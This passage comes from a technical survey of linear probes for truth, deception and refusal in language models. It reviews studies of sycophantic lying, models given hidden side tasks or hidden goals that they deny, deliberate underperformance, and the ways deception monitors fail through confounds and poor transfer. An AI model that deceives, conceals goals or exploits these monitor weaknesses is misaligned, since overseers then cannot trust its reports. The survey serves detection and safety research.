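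The failures on held-out tasks matter for anyone using such a probe as a warning system. Azizian and colleagues wanted at most 30% of incorrect answers to pass as correct. With the usual cut-off, 34% passed on average, but the 80th percentile across tasks was 69%. A stricter calibration method, designed for several tasks, lowered the average to 9%, but it recognised only 24% of the correct answers.

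Ha and Vo (2025), in *Toward Better Generalisation in Uncertainty Estimators*, also studied models' own answers and found little benefit from a second source. They trained classifiers on one or two datasets and tested them on a third. In nine comparisons across two models, training on two datasets gave an AUROC between 0.01 lower and 0.02 higher than training on the better of the two alone. Matching the better one has some value, since researchers don't know in advance which it will be. The classifiers were random forests, which combine many decision trees, so the result concerns how classifiers transfer in general rather than how directions do.

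### How one shared direction could give the same results

Azizian and colleagues compared only directions that were the weights of trained classifiers. As the example of truth and fame showed, such weights tilt to cancel whatever else varies in the training data. If different things vary in different tasks, the weights will differ even when truth shifts the activations the same way in every task.

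Suppose the means of correct and incorrect answers differ by 3 along the same unit vector $c$ in all seven tasks. Background noise has variance 1 in every direction. Each task $k$ also has a nuisance with variance 9 along $0.8c + 0.6u_k$, where the $u_k$ are at right angles to $c$ and to one another. Centre each task's activations at zero. The formula $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu^+ - \mu^-)$ then gives the probe for task $k$ weights proportional to

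$$0.424\,c - 0.432\,u_k$$

The cosine similarity between any two of these probes is 0.49, although the difference in means is the same in every task. The table gives the AUROC on one task for each kind of direction in the experiments above.

| Direction | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Probe trained on that task | 0.92 |
| One probe trained on all seven tasks | 0.83 |
| Sum of the seven separate probes | 0.81 |
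| Best combination of the six other probes | 0.79 |
| Probe trained on one other task | 0.78 |
| The shared direction $c$ | 0.79 |

This example reproduces the pattern that Azizian and colleagues found. The cosines are below 0.5, transfer is poor, no combination of the other tasks' probes matches the target task's own probe, and joint training works about as well as adding the probes. Their experiments therefore can't distinguish separate truth directions from a single direction accompanied by different nuisances in each task. Comparing the differences in means across tasks would help, because they are identical in the example but would be nearly orthogonal if the tasks had nothing in common.

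The results of Liu and colleagues fit the example fairly well. Across tasks, the difference in means was slightly more accurate than logistic regression in LLaMA-2-7B-chat and clearly more accurate in Mistral-7B. When the training data included the test dataset, logistic regression was more accurate by 7 points, as expected if its tilt helped mainly on the sources it was fitted to.

Azizian and colleagues also plotted the activations in two dimensions and found that the tasks formed separate clusters, with correct and incorrect answers mixed inside each. In the notation for pooled sources, the clusters' positions reflect the midpoints $m_k$, while truth directions depend on the differences $d_k$, so the differences can be parallel even when the clusters are far apart.

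### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lying

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue that a model can have several kinds of truth direction at once, with some that work in every domain, some in only one, and others in several but not all. A probe trained on one domain picks up a mixture of these directions, so poor transfer to other domains does not prove that the model lacks a general one.

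The researchers built datasets for five kinds of truth: definitional ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical, logical, fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethical. Gemini-3-Pro wrote about 1,200 true and false claims for each kind except the ethical one, which uses 4,000 examples from an existing benchmark. In most examples, the user's turn asked for a fact, and the researchers supplied the true or false claim as the model's reply.

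Another dataset covers sycophantic lying, in which a model abandons its own answer to agree with the user. The researchers first recorded a model's answers to multiple-choice science questions. They then asked each question again, adding a short biography that presented the user as a scientist with a preferred answer. If the model had chosen A but now agreed with the user on D, the reply counted as a lie. The paired honest example had the same question and biography, but the user preferred A and the model said A. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so a probe can't tell lies from honest answers just by detecting agreement. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct changed its answer to match the user's 8.5% of the time.

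For expectation-inverted lying, Ying and colleagues prompted the model to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. Since following this prompt means making false statements, they counted false statements as honest and true statements as lies.

In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, probes trained and tested on the same domain had an AUROC above 0.95. Probes for the five kinds of truth also worked well on one another's data and on some of three existing deception benchmarks, but their AUROC was only about 0.55 on the sycophantic and expectation-inverted data. A single probe trained on all the domains performed nearly as well as the best separate probes, including on those two datasets.

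The labels in the expectation-inverted dataset reverse literal truth, so a probe for literal truth would have an AUROC near 0 on it, and a probe for honesty as the labels define it would have an AUROC near 1. The probes scored about 0.55, so they tracked neither consistently. A probe trained on the expectation-inverted data instead had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth, so it partly tracked literal truth with the sign reversed.

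The jointly trained probe must score true statements above false ones after the neutral prompt and below them after the dishonest-person prompt. If truth always added the same vector $c$ to the activations, no direction $w$ could do this, because $w \cdot c$ would have to be both positive and negative. The model must therefore encode some combination of truth and instruction. The probe isn't a direction for literal truth, though it may be general across these datasets.

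Transfer to sycophancy also depended on the model's training. Ying and colleagues compared chat models with their base models, which have learned to predict text but have not yet been trained as assistants. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying in the base versions of both the 70-billion- and 8-billion-parameter Llama models. In the chat versions, the AUROC was 0.62 and 0.59, respectively. Two Qwen models showed the same pattern, but only with more strongly regularised probes. Ying and colleagues suggest that this separation between sycophantic lying and ordinary falsehood may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic, though the correlation doesn't establish which causes which.

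### A similarity measure that predicts transfer

Ordinary cosine similarity gave a misleading picture of these probes. It was near zero for most pairs of domains, including pairs with excellent transfer, such as definitional and empirical truth, where the AUROC was 0.99. Ying and colleagues therefore used the Mahalanobis cosine, which weights the comparison by the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the test data:

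$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}$$

The Mahalanobis cosine of two probes is the correlation between the scores they give to the test examples. For example, two probes with weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal. If the first coordinate has a standard deviation of 1 and the second a standard deviation of 0.01, the second hardly affects any score, so the probes rank examples almost identically and their Mahalanobis cosine is 0.9998. Real activations resemble this example, because fewer than 100 of the 8,192 dimensions of Llama-3.3-70B account for most of the variation in the data. The weights in the remaining dimensions can differ without affecting the classification.

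The Mahalanobis cosine predicted the AUROC of a transferred probe with an $R^2$ of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. ($R^2$ is the share of the variation in one quantity explained by a straight-line fit on another.) A follow-up paper, *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity* (Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte, 2026), reports $R^2$ values above 0.93 across three models, several layers, and tasks that include gender classification. The $R^2$ values for the ordinary cosine ranged from 0.06 to 0.72.

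The follow-up also explains why the fit is so close. Let $s$ be the gap between the two groups' average scores under the transferred probe, divided by the standard deviation within the groups. With equally large groups and normally distributed scores,

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt2}\right), \qquad \cos_\Sigma \approx \frac{s}{\sqrt{4+s^2}}$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The approximation holds when the target task's own probe separates the groups very well. Both quantities depend only on $s$, and the curves bend in similar ways:

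| $s$ | Mahalanobis cosine | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.98 |

AUROC is close to 0.5 plus 0.58 times the cosine throughout. When a target probe separates its groups almost perfectly, its scores nearly match the labels. Another probe's correlation with those scores is then close to its correlation with the labels, which is almost what AUROC measures.

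So the $R^2$ of 0.98 does not explain why some domains transfer and others don't. Researchers also can't use the measure to predict transfer to an unfamiliar domain, because computing it requires labelled data from that domain and a probe trained on it. The measure does show that a low ordinary cosine between two probes is weak evidence that they detect different things. The close fit also depends on the kind of probe, and $R^2$ falls to 0.79 for probes based on differences in means.

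### Removing directions in stages

To find general and specific directions separately, Ying and colleagues adapted iterative nullspace projection (INLP). Their version, Stratified INLP, works as follows.

1. Train a probe on all the domains together and keep its direction.
2. Delete that direction from every activation, train a new probe on what remains, and repeat until there are five directions at right angles to one another.
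3. Do the same for groups of domains that still share directions, such as definitional, empirical and fictional truth.
4. Train on one domain at a time, using what remains, to obtain directions specific to that domain.

The first general direction had an accuracy between 85% on logical claims and 100% on a benchmark about insider trading, and the next four also did well in all the domains. Most directions from step 4 were accurate in their own domain and close to chance elsewhere. For step 3, the main text lists nine directions shared by groups of domains, but the appendix lists 17.

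The second erasure experiment used LEACE, which makes the two groups' means equal in a chosen dataset. The researchers used it to remove one kind of truth, such as empirical truth, from all the activations, then trained new probes on every domain and repeated the transfer tests. Probes for the erased kind of truth fell to chance, as expected. Probes for the other kinds still worked almost perfectly in their own domains, but transferred well to some domains and failed completely on others.

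Since the other probes survived, the domains can't all depend on exactly the same single direction. The uneven transfer is more informative, because it bears on directions of intermediate generality. Suppose each domain's difference vector were $c$ plus a part of its own, $d_A = c + a$, $d_B = c + b$ and $d_E = c + e$, with the own parts all at right angles. Before erasure, $d_A \cdot d_B = \|c\|^2$. Deleting the direction $d_E$ reduces this to

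$$\|c\|^2\,\frac{\|e\|^2}{\|c\|^2 + \|e\|^2}$$

which involves only $c$ and the erased domain, so it is the same for every remaining pair. Erasing empirical truth would then weaken transfer between all the other domains to a similar degree. That some pairs lost it completely and others kept it suggests that some directions belong to several domains but not all, although differences in noise between domains could also contribute.

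Ying and colleagues also fitted a model in which each set of domains has its own shared subspace, with a penalty that favours few subspaces. The model gave the largest subspaces to sets of three to six domains. They describe this as mathematical validation of the hypothesis, but the model assumes that transfer comes from overlapping subspaces. It also cannot represent transfer below chance, so it cannot account for the probe with an AUROC of 0.28.

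### Whether the general direction is only a sum

The jointly trained probe was tested on the same domains it was trained on. As shown earlier, a sum of unrelated directions, one for each domain, can pass such a test.

In the simplest case, Stratified INLP would expose a mere sum. Suppose each domain $k$ separates its groups along a single unit vector $e_k$, all at right angles, and the first joint probe is $e_1 + \dots + e_K$. Any later direction $w$ has to be orthogonal to it, so

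$$w \cdot e_1 + w \cdot e_2 + \dots + w \cdot e_K = 0$$

These terms can't all be positive, so no second direction would work in every domain. Ying and colleagues found five.

But this argument may not hold for real probes, for two reasons. First, probes that are orthogonal by ordinary cosine can still read the same quantity. If the first coordinate in the example of (1, 1) and (1, −1) stands for the sum, deleting the first probe leaves a second, orthogonal probe that reads the same sum, so five orthogonal directions could be five versions of one. Second, each domain may have several separate directions of its own, which INLP could combine into several sums. Ying and colleagues extracted four further directions from each domain after removing the shared ones, so there may be enough directions for this.

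Transfer between individual domains is better evidence against a mere sum of separate directions. A probe trained only on definitional claims classifies empirical claims with an AUROC of 0.99, even though it can't include a separate direction for them. The five kinds of truth therefore share something, but it may partly be a confound. Gemini-3-Pro often made a true claim false by adding "not", which would associate negation with falsehood in four of the five datasets. The ethical examples come from another source and use different reply formats, so their transfer to and from the other four is harder to explain this way.

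There is no comparable evidence for sycophantic lying. Probes trained on the other kinds of truth reached an AUROC of at most about 0.6 on it in the chat models, and probes trained on it did not transfer to the other kinds. The joint direction may well combine one part for ordinary truth and another for sycophancy. One could test this directly by repeating the first stage of Stratified INLP without the sycophantic data and testing the resulting directions on that data.

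### Steering with general and specific directions

Ying and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with one general direction and 14 domain-specific ones. For each of 1,024 factual questions, they paired the correct answer with an incorrect one of the same type, such as another person's name. They measured the change in

$$\log P(\text{correct}) - \log P(\text{incorrect})$$

The domain-specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, which increased the odds in favour of the correct answer by about 5%. The general direction lowered it by 0.07, which reduced those odds by about 7%. These small effects were largest on questions where the model already strongly favoured the correct answer, so steering mostly changed the model's confidence without correcting its mistakes.

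If the general direction were a sum of many specific ones, rescaled to length one, each part would be short and steering would be weak, but that alone wouldn't make the effect negative. Ying and colleagues point out that the general direction also contains variation related to sycophancy, and the direction specific to sycophancy lowered the difference even more than the general one did. The specific directions also had an advantage on the test because most of them came from factual statements similar to its questions. A general direction might compare better on a test that covered several kinds of truth.

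### How far the results conflict

The titles of the two papers suggest a direct contradiction, but their results agree wherever the experiments are comparable.

| Study | What was true or false | Held-out source | All sources included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Supplied answers | About 70% accuracy | 79% accuracy with logistic regression |
| Azizian and colleagues | The model's own answers | Large drop on every task | Slightly below separate probes |
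| Ha and Vo | The model's own answers | AUROC of 0.55–0.74 | Not reported |
| Ying and colleagues | Mostly supplied statements | Good among five kinds of truth, about 0.55 on the two difficult datasets | Close to the best separate probes |

Azizian and colleagues and Ying and colleagues both find that one linear probe trained on every task does nearly as well as separate probes for each task. Azizian and colleagues interpret the single probe as a sum of orthogonal directions, while Ying and colleagues interpret it as recovering a general direction. The probe's performance on the training tasks doesn't favour either interpretation. Both papers also report that probes fail on some tasks left out of training, and they differ mainly in how many of these tasks the probes transfer to well.

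Ying and colleagues attribute the low cosines in the earlier paper to the choice of measure. They are probably right that these cosines don't show orthogonality in any useful sense. But the Mahalanobis cosine is high only when transfer is good, so changing the measure wouldn't make the probes of Azizian and colleagues transfer. The probes' failures on biology and arithmetic need another explanation.

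Probes for truthfulness may work differently on supplied statements than on a model's own answers. When a researcher supplies the statement "Humans have 24 pairs of chromosomes", the model has probably learned the right number and can represent the statement as false. When the model itself answers a question incorrectly, it often has no better answer available. A probe then has to rely on signs of uncertainty, which may differ between a name the model can't recall and a slip in a long calculation. So even if a model represents the truth of statements in one common way, it may represent the correctness of its own answers less uniformly.

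But the studies also differ in other ways. Azizian and colleagues read the final token, mostly at the last layer, whereas Ying and colleagues averaged over the reply's tokens at a middle layer, chosen for how well it transferred between the five kinds of truth. Liu and colleagues used many more training sources than the others. Testing supplied and self-generated answers with the same questions, model and layer would show how much of the disagreement comes from the concept itself.

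### The same statements after a different instruction

Changing the prompt can change a truth direction even when the statements stay the same. Poulis and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct statements either alone or between the question "Is the following correct?" and the cue "Answer:", and trained separate probes for the two formats. In some layers, the two formats gave almost orthogonal directions for simple facts about cities, their negations and conjunctions of two facts. Different wordings of the instruction, however, gave very similar directions.

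The low cosines again make the directions look more different than they are. For simple facts and their negations, probes trained on statements without a prompt transferred poorly to statements with one in some layers, but not all. For arithmetic, the probes still worked on prompted statements, though less well. Asking the model about correctness also made directions from different tasks more compatible. At layer 25, a probe trained on sums with two operations transferred only weakly to facts about cities when the statements had no instruction before them, but reached an AUROC of 0.96 when they did.

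The instruction did not help with harder tasks. One dataset contained statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on these statements, without an instruction, had an AUROC of 0.82, but a probe trained on lists of two cities had only 0.57. With two cities, the model can check each fact without counting. So even a source from the same domain with nearly the same wording may fail to transfer when the model has to work out the answer differently. This could also partly explain why the arithmetic probes of Azizian and colleagues were isolated.

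Poulis and colleagues ran control experiments to test which part of the prompt changed the direction. Replacing the colon after "Answer" with a full stop made little difference. Keeping the question but dropping the word "Answer" gave directions close to those for statements alone, so the question was not enough by itself to change the direction. Replacing the question with a meaningless phrase, while keeping the statement and "Answer:" after it, also produced low cosines, though less extreme ones, and transfer between tasks stayed about the same as without a prompt. Much of the change in direction therefore seems to come from reading the activation where the model is about to answer, while the better transfer also requires asking the model to judge the statement.

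## Deception detectors trained on several kinds of lying

A deception detector is useful only if it works on lies that differ from its training examples. Researchers can train one probe on many kinds of deception, or train a separate probe for each kind they worry about. Either way, they have to decide what counts as a different kind, because a dataset can cover many subjects and still contain only lies that were produced in the same way.

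### Pairs made by an instruction

The most common method, which Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced in 2025, is to instruct the model to deceive. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes it in detail. The researcher gives the model a system prompt (an instruction that comes before the conversation) to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and supplies a factual statement as the model's reply. A second example has the same statement after a prompt to pretend to be deceptive. The researcher then trains a logistic regression probe to predict from the activations which prompt came first. Training leaves out the last five tokens, so the probe uses the activations for "The blue whale is the" but not for the word that makes the statement true or false.

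The two replies are identical, so their content should roughly cancel, leaving any intention to deceive and the wording of the deceptive prompt, which is a confound. Adding more statements can't separate the two, because every deceptive example uses the same instruction.

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) provides evidence that this confound matters. Kumar asked four Gemma 3 models, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, 1,000 factual questions each, once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to answer falsely. When instructed to answer falsely, the models still gave the correct answer 29–41% of the time. Probes detected these failed lies about as well as the successful ones. The AUROC was 0.999 for failed lies and 0.998 for successful ones in the 4-billion-parameter model, and 0.998 and 1.000 respectively in the largest. The probes therefore respond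 to the instruction, or to an intention it creates, rather than to the falsity of the answer. In all four models, the AUROC exceeded 0.98 within the first fifth of the layers, which fits the simpler explanation that the probes detect the instruction in the prompt.

Changing the subject of the lies doesn't test for this confound. *Rift* (2026) trained a probe on lies about geography, and the probe perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history in a small Qwen model. But all the lies came from the same template, so the three subjects count as one source, and the paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned the template.

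### Changing the instruction or the facts

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma-2-9B, varying the pair of instructions, the facts, the layer and the tokens. The facts came from Azaria and Mitchell's statements and 11 new datasets, with categories such as comparisons, causal chains and negations. They then used an analysis of variance to estimate how much of the variation in the probes' AUROC came from each of the four choices, and repeated the analysis on Llama-3.3-70B.

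| Choice | Share of variance, Gemma-2-9B | Share of variance, Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction pair | 70.6% | 71.0% |
| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Training facts | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens | 0.6% | 0.3% |
| Unexplained | 23.6% | 18.4% |

These shares depend on how widely the researchers varied each choice. In Llama, doubling the spread of the training facts' effects would quadruple their variance and raise their share from 4.5% to 16%. The instructions would still account for 63%, so the ranking is fairly secure.

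Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes detect an intention to deceive, which depends on the instruction rather than the facts. The analysis is consistent with that explanation, but it would give the same result if the probes detected the wording of the instructions, because instructions that ask for different kinds of deception also use different words.

They then compared specialised probes with a general one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote instruction pairs for 16 kinds of deception, including white lies, bluffs, concealment, partial truths and lying under pressure. It also wrote 34 pairs that varied only the phrasing of a general request for honesty or dishonesty. They trained one probe for Gemma-2-9B on each pair and tested the probes on ten datasets of that model's replies in other scenarios, such as defending a company's reputation or deliberately doing badly on a test.

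| Probe | How the researchers chose it | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Standard instruction pair | In advance | 0.689 |
| Best single pair | On 150 examples from three of the datasets | 0.721 |
| Best specialised pair for each dataset | By its results on that dataset | 0.797 |

The benefit of specialisation varied widely. On a game in which the model tries to convince someone of a falsehood, the standard probe scored 0.984 and the best specialised one 0.985. On lies told under pressure about known facts, the standard probe scored 0.374, which is worse than guessing, while a probe trained with an instruction to give the more convenient answer, accurate or not, scored 0.697.

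The figure of 0.797 is too high because the researchers used the test labels to pick the best probes. One of the datasets has only 54 examples. In a sample that small, the measured AUROC of a probe whose true AUROC is 0.7 varies by about 0.07 from sample to sample, and the highest-scoring of 16 equally good probes would score up to 0.13 above its true value. A split-half check suggests that the differences between probes are partly real. The specialised probe that did best on one half of a dataset also did best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance.

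In another test, the researchers generated new examples of each kind of deception, using instructions worded differently from those in training. For 8 of the 16 kinds, the probe trained on that kind ranked among the top three of 16, where chance would give three kinds. Many other probes also did well on evasion, hoaxes and forgery, so the probes share part of their signal. The probes' scores fell into four groups, so detecting all 16 kinds doesn't require 16 separate detectors. In the group that included probes for evasion, exaggeration and white lies, the average correlation was 0.85.

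The comparison leaves out a multi-source probe trained on all 16 kinds of deception together. The "best single pair" is still a single-source probe, which the researchers selected from many candidates. The results therefore show that no one instruction pair they tried works well everywhere, which is a weaker claim than the title's. Probes trained on the test datasets themselves scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the information was available in the activations, but training on the instruction pairs mostly did not recover it.

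### Three kinds of deception in Gemma 3

Kumar tested whether probes trained on one of three datasets worked on the others. The first dataset contains the instructed lies described above, the second has role-play in which a character must deceive someone, and the third has answers that contradict what the model appears to believe. Probes scored at least 0.98 on new examples from the dataset they were trained on, but much lower on the other two.

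| Training data → test data | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies → role-play | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Instructed lies → contradicted beliefs | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.75 | 0.15 |
| Role-play → instructed lies | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Role-play → contradicted beliefs | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.22 |
| Contradicted beliefs → instructed lies | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
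| Contradicted beliefs → role-play | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

Kumar attributes the failures to "geometric disjointness", meaning that the model represents the three kinds of deception in separate places. That fits the last row, where every value is close to 0.5. It doesn't fit the value of 0.15 for the largest model, because a probe that ranks examples backwards this consistently relies on a feature that is present in both datasets but has the opposite correlation with deception in each. The feature may be a confound, such as a style of answering that accompanies lies in one dataset and honesty in the other.

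Combining sources helps most when a confound is reversed between them, as with affirmative and negated statements. Kumar does not report a probe trained on all three datasets, so we can't tell from his transfer results whether such a probe would work.

He also checked whether the failures came from reading the wrong layer. Retraining each probe at the layer that suited the test dataset did not improve the average for the two larger models. The size of the remaining gap is uncertain because his averages before retraining (0.711 and 0.602) don't match the transfer results above, which average 0.575 and 0.418.

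#### What the geometry tests can show

An ordinary linear probe, which uses a single direction, had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on the instructed lies. Kumar nevertheless rejects the idea that a single direction represents deception, even within these lies, because a classifier restricted to the first principal component of the activations reached only 0.61–0.80, while one that used five components reached 0.91–0.99. The first component may have little to do with deception. Suppose the subject of the question varies along one axis with a standard deviation of 5, and deception shifts activations by 2 along another axis where the noise has a standard deviation of 1. The first component then lies along the subject axis and has an AUROC of 0.5, although the deception axis alone gives 0.92.

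In a second test, Kumar looked for a subspace in the differences between paired deceptive and honest activations. He randomly reversed the signs of the differences and compared the principal components before and after. No component was larger than expected by chance in any dataset, so he concludes that deception does not form a coherent subspace.

This test probably could not have found one. Let $d_i$ be the differences and $\bar d$ their mean. Standard PCA subtracts the mean and analyses

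$$C = \frac1n \sum_i d_i d_i^\top - \bar d\,\bar d^\top$$

Reversing the sign of a whole vector $d_i$ leaves $d_i d_i^\top$ unchanged, but random reversals bring the mean close to zero. The covariance of the randomised data is therefore approximately $C + \bar d\,\bar d^\top$, whose eigenvalues are at least as large as those of $C$, the covariance of the real data. A consistent deception direction makes $\bar d$ longer, which raises the threshold that the real data must exceed. If the software did not subtract the mean, the real and randomised results would be identical. The reported ratios of the first real eigenvalue to the threshold lie between 0.80 and 1.00, as this calculation predicts. The poor transfer between datasets is therefore much better evidence of differences between kinds of deception than either geometry test.

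### More variety usually means more data

In one experiment, Kumar combined sources that differed in writing style. He generated instructed lies and honest answers in eight styles, such as academic, poetic and sarcastic, and added four of the styles to the original training data. On the other four, the mean AUROC rose from 0.916 to 0.979 in the 4-billion-parameter model and from 0.921 to 0.983 in the largest. Most of the gain came from sarcastic and Shakespearean answers, since the original probe was already almost perfect on childlike ones.

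This is a held-out-source test for style but not for the instruction, because all eight styles used the same two commands, to answer honestly or to give a deliberately false answer. A probe that only recognised those commands, whatever the style, would pass.

The probe trained on more styles also had more training examples, so the gain could come from variety, quantity or both. Most experiments with several sources have this problem, because researchers usually add a new source to the data they already have.

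In the lie-detection experiments of *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), training sets grew from 100 to 3,000 transcripts. By 3,000, they contained every available statement, so the last increases only added more transcripts about the same statements. If performance levels off there, the cause may be a lack of new statements, and more varied data could still help.

### Twenty-eight families at a fixed size

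In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) varied the number of sources while holding the number of examples fixed, to separate the effect of variety from that of quantity. Their dataset, FIBS, contains 163,016 transcripts in 28 families, each with its own topic or format. They label a reply as deceptive if the model states something it believes is false. In nearly all the training data, either common knowledge or something earlier in the transcript shows what the model should believe.

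Nineteen of the families take an existing conversation and add a question about it, such as "Did you answer accurately?" This produces four kinds of example.

| Original answer | Reply to the added question | Label |
|---|---|---|
| True | Yes | Honest |
| True | No | Deceptive |
| False | Yes | Deceptive |
| False | No | Honest |

Neither the original answer nor the word "yes" or "no" predicts the label by itself, and a linear probe can't succeed by adding separate scores for the two. If a false original answer adds $u$ to the score and "No" adds $v$, the two honest examples score 0 and $u + v$, and the two deceptive ones score $v$ and $u$. Both pairs have the same total, so no cut-off can put both deceptive examples above both honest ones. A successful linear probe must therefore use a combination the model has already computed, such as whether the reply matches the facts. This design is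 a substantial improvement on instructed pairs.

Most of the other families contain replies that models wrote while they played deception games, faced pressure to lie, or played a disreputable character. Hollinsworth and colleagues also balanced the labels and controlled for transcript length.

The researchers tested the probes on SHADE-Arena, a benchmark that was not in the training data. In SHADE-Arena, a model uses software tools to complete a task for a user, and in half the runs it also has a hidden instruction to do something the user did not request. After each step, the researchers added the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probes' scores for the replies "No" and "Yes". They labelled steps from the start of the hidden task onwards as positive and all other steps, including every step of the honest runs, as negative.

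These labels limit how much a probe gains from detecting the hidden instruction, which is present from the beginning of the run. Given the step counts for Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a probe that recognised only this instruction would have an AUROC of 0.83. The strongest probes trained on all of FIBS reached 0.987.

For the experiment on variety, the researchers put the families in a random order and took equal numbers of examples from the first $k$ families, $N$ in total. They did this for ten orders and four types of probe, which made 640 probes, all on Qwen3.5-397B-A17B. One type averages linear probes from six layers, another averages small neural networks from the same layers, and the other two combine information across layers and tokens.

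| Total examples $N$ | Numbers of families $k$ | Effect of more families on AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1, 3, 7, 14, 28 | Too variable to tell |
| 6,000 | 1, 3, 7, 14, 28 | Gains of 0.016–0.049 over a single family for three types of probe |
| 15,000 | 3, 7, 14, 28 | At most 0.015 |
| 39,000 | 14, 28 | At most 0.005 |

Each of the 108 comparisons set training on more families against training on fewer. The 95% interval excluded zero in 17 of them, with 16 gains from using more families and one loss. Chance alone would produce about three gains and three losses. Using more families therefore helped slightly, mostly when compared with using only one.

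The flat results at larger training set sizes are less informative than they look. No single family has enough examples to fill a training set of 15,000, so the single-family comparison, which accounted for most of the gains at 6,000, is missing there. At 39,000, the experiment compares only 14 families with 28. Going from 14 to 28 sources raises the held-out AUROC by only 0.01 even in the earlier toy model, where every source has an unrelated confound and variety matters a great deal.

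The 28 families may also be less varied than they appear, because 19 of them use an added question, as does the test. A randomly chosen family has a 68% chance of using this format, and a random set of three has a 97% chance of including at least one that does. The advantage over a single family could therefore come largely from having the test's format in the training data. A test without the added question might show a larger benefit from variety, as Liu and colleagues found when they held out whole tasks.

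More data from the same 28 families continued to help. Increasing the training set from 39,000 examples to all 152,980 available raised the AUROC on Qwen3.5-397B-A17B by 0.003 to 0.010, depending on the type of probe. The gains were similarly small on two other models, except that the averaged neural networks improved by 0.175 on Kimi K3.

### One broad detector or several

FIBS is the best evidence here for a broad detector. Probes trained on it also detected falsehoods that a reader could not identify from the transcript. Every type of probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98 at distinguishing truthful from false answers to politically sensitive questions in five of six models developed in China, all but the smallest. The probe that reads across layers and tokens with a small transformer was also tested on eight models that researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. Its AUROC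 was above 0.90 on five of them, but only 0.63 on one. Its median of 0.908 was no better than the 0.913 from asking the model whether it had been truthful and using its probabilities of answering "yes" or "no".

A broad detector may use more than one direction. On new examples from the included families, linear probes at single layers of Qwen3.5-397B-A17B had an average AUROC of 0.925, compared with 0.998 for the small transformer. Part of this gap comes from the transformer's access to more layers and tokens, and better tuning would probably have improved the linear probes. On SHADE-Arena, the averaged linear probes came within 0.05 of the other types on most of the larger models but fell behind on Kimi K3, at 0.89 against 0.98. One direction per layer captures much of what the 28 families have in common, but more flexible probes can use more information.

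Kumar and Natarajan and colleagues found that probes trained on one kind of lie transfer poorly to others, and the case for separate detectors rests on this result. But the result applies to single-source probes. Ying and colleagues found that a probe trained jointly on several kinds could detect even sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying, which probes for other kinds of truth mostly missed. None of the three deception studies trains a broad probe and a set of specialised probes on the same total number of examples and tests both on a kind of lie absent from training.

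Separate detectors also have a practical drawback, because picking the right one requires knowing which kind of deception to expect. The 0.797 average of Natarajan and colleagues assumes this knowledge. Without it, a monitor has to run all the probes and flag a reply if any of them does. If 16 independent probes each flag 1% of honest replies, together they flag 15%. Lowering the total to 1% requires a much stricter threshold for each. For a probe whose scores are normally distributed, with group means three standard deviations apart, the share of lies detected would fall from 75% to 41%. The drop would be smaller for the actual probes, because their scores are correlated and a few could replace all 16.

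Specialised probes make more sense when a developer has a particular risk in mind, and when the kinds of deception don't share a definition. FIBS labels only statements that the model believes are false. Several of Natarajan and colleagues' categories, such as evasion and partial truth, cover replies that mislead without saying anything false. Hollinsworth and colleagues did not train their probes to detect such replies, and adding more families of false statements to the training data would not enable them to.

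## Refusal directions from different categories of request

Chat models refuse to help with crimes, but they also decline questions they can't answer, tasks that require a body, and messages too vague to act on. As with deception, researchers can extract a refusal direction from one of these categories or from several.

The best-known result used only one category of request, harmful instructions. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They took 128 harmful instructions from four datasets (AdvBench, MaliciousInstruct, TDC2023 and HarmBench) and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions, and computed the difference between the models' mean activations on the two sets. Adding this direction made the models refuse harmless requests, such as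 when Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga. Arditi and colleagues concluded that a single direction mediates refusal in each model, but they couldn't tell from this experiment whether other reasons for refusing would give the same direction.

### Refusal and harmfulness in the same contrast

Harmfulness is a confound because the models refuse nearly all the harmful instructions and answer nearly all the harmless ones. Harmfulness and refusal can have quite different directions. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports a cosine similarity of 0.16 between the two directions in GPT-OSS, although it measures them at different tokens.

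Researchers can instead keep harmfulness roughly constant, as *ALTSTEER* (2026) does by comparing harmful prompts that a model refuses with harmful prompts that it answers. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) measured how much this choice matters in Gemma-2-9B.

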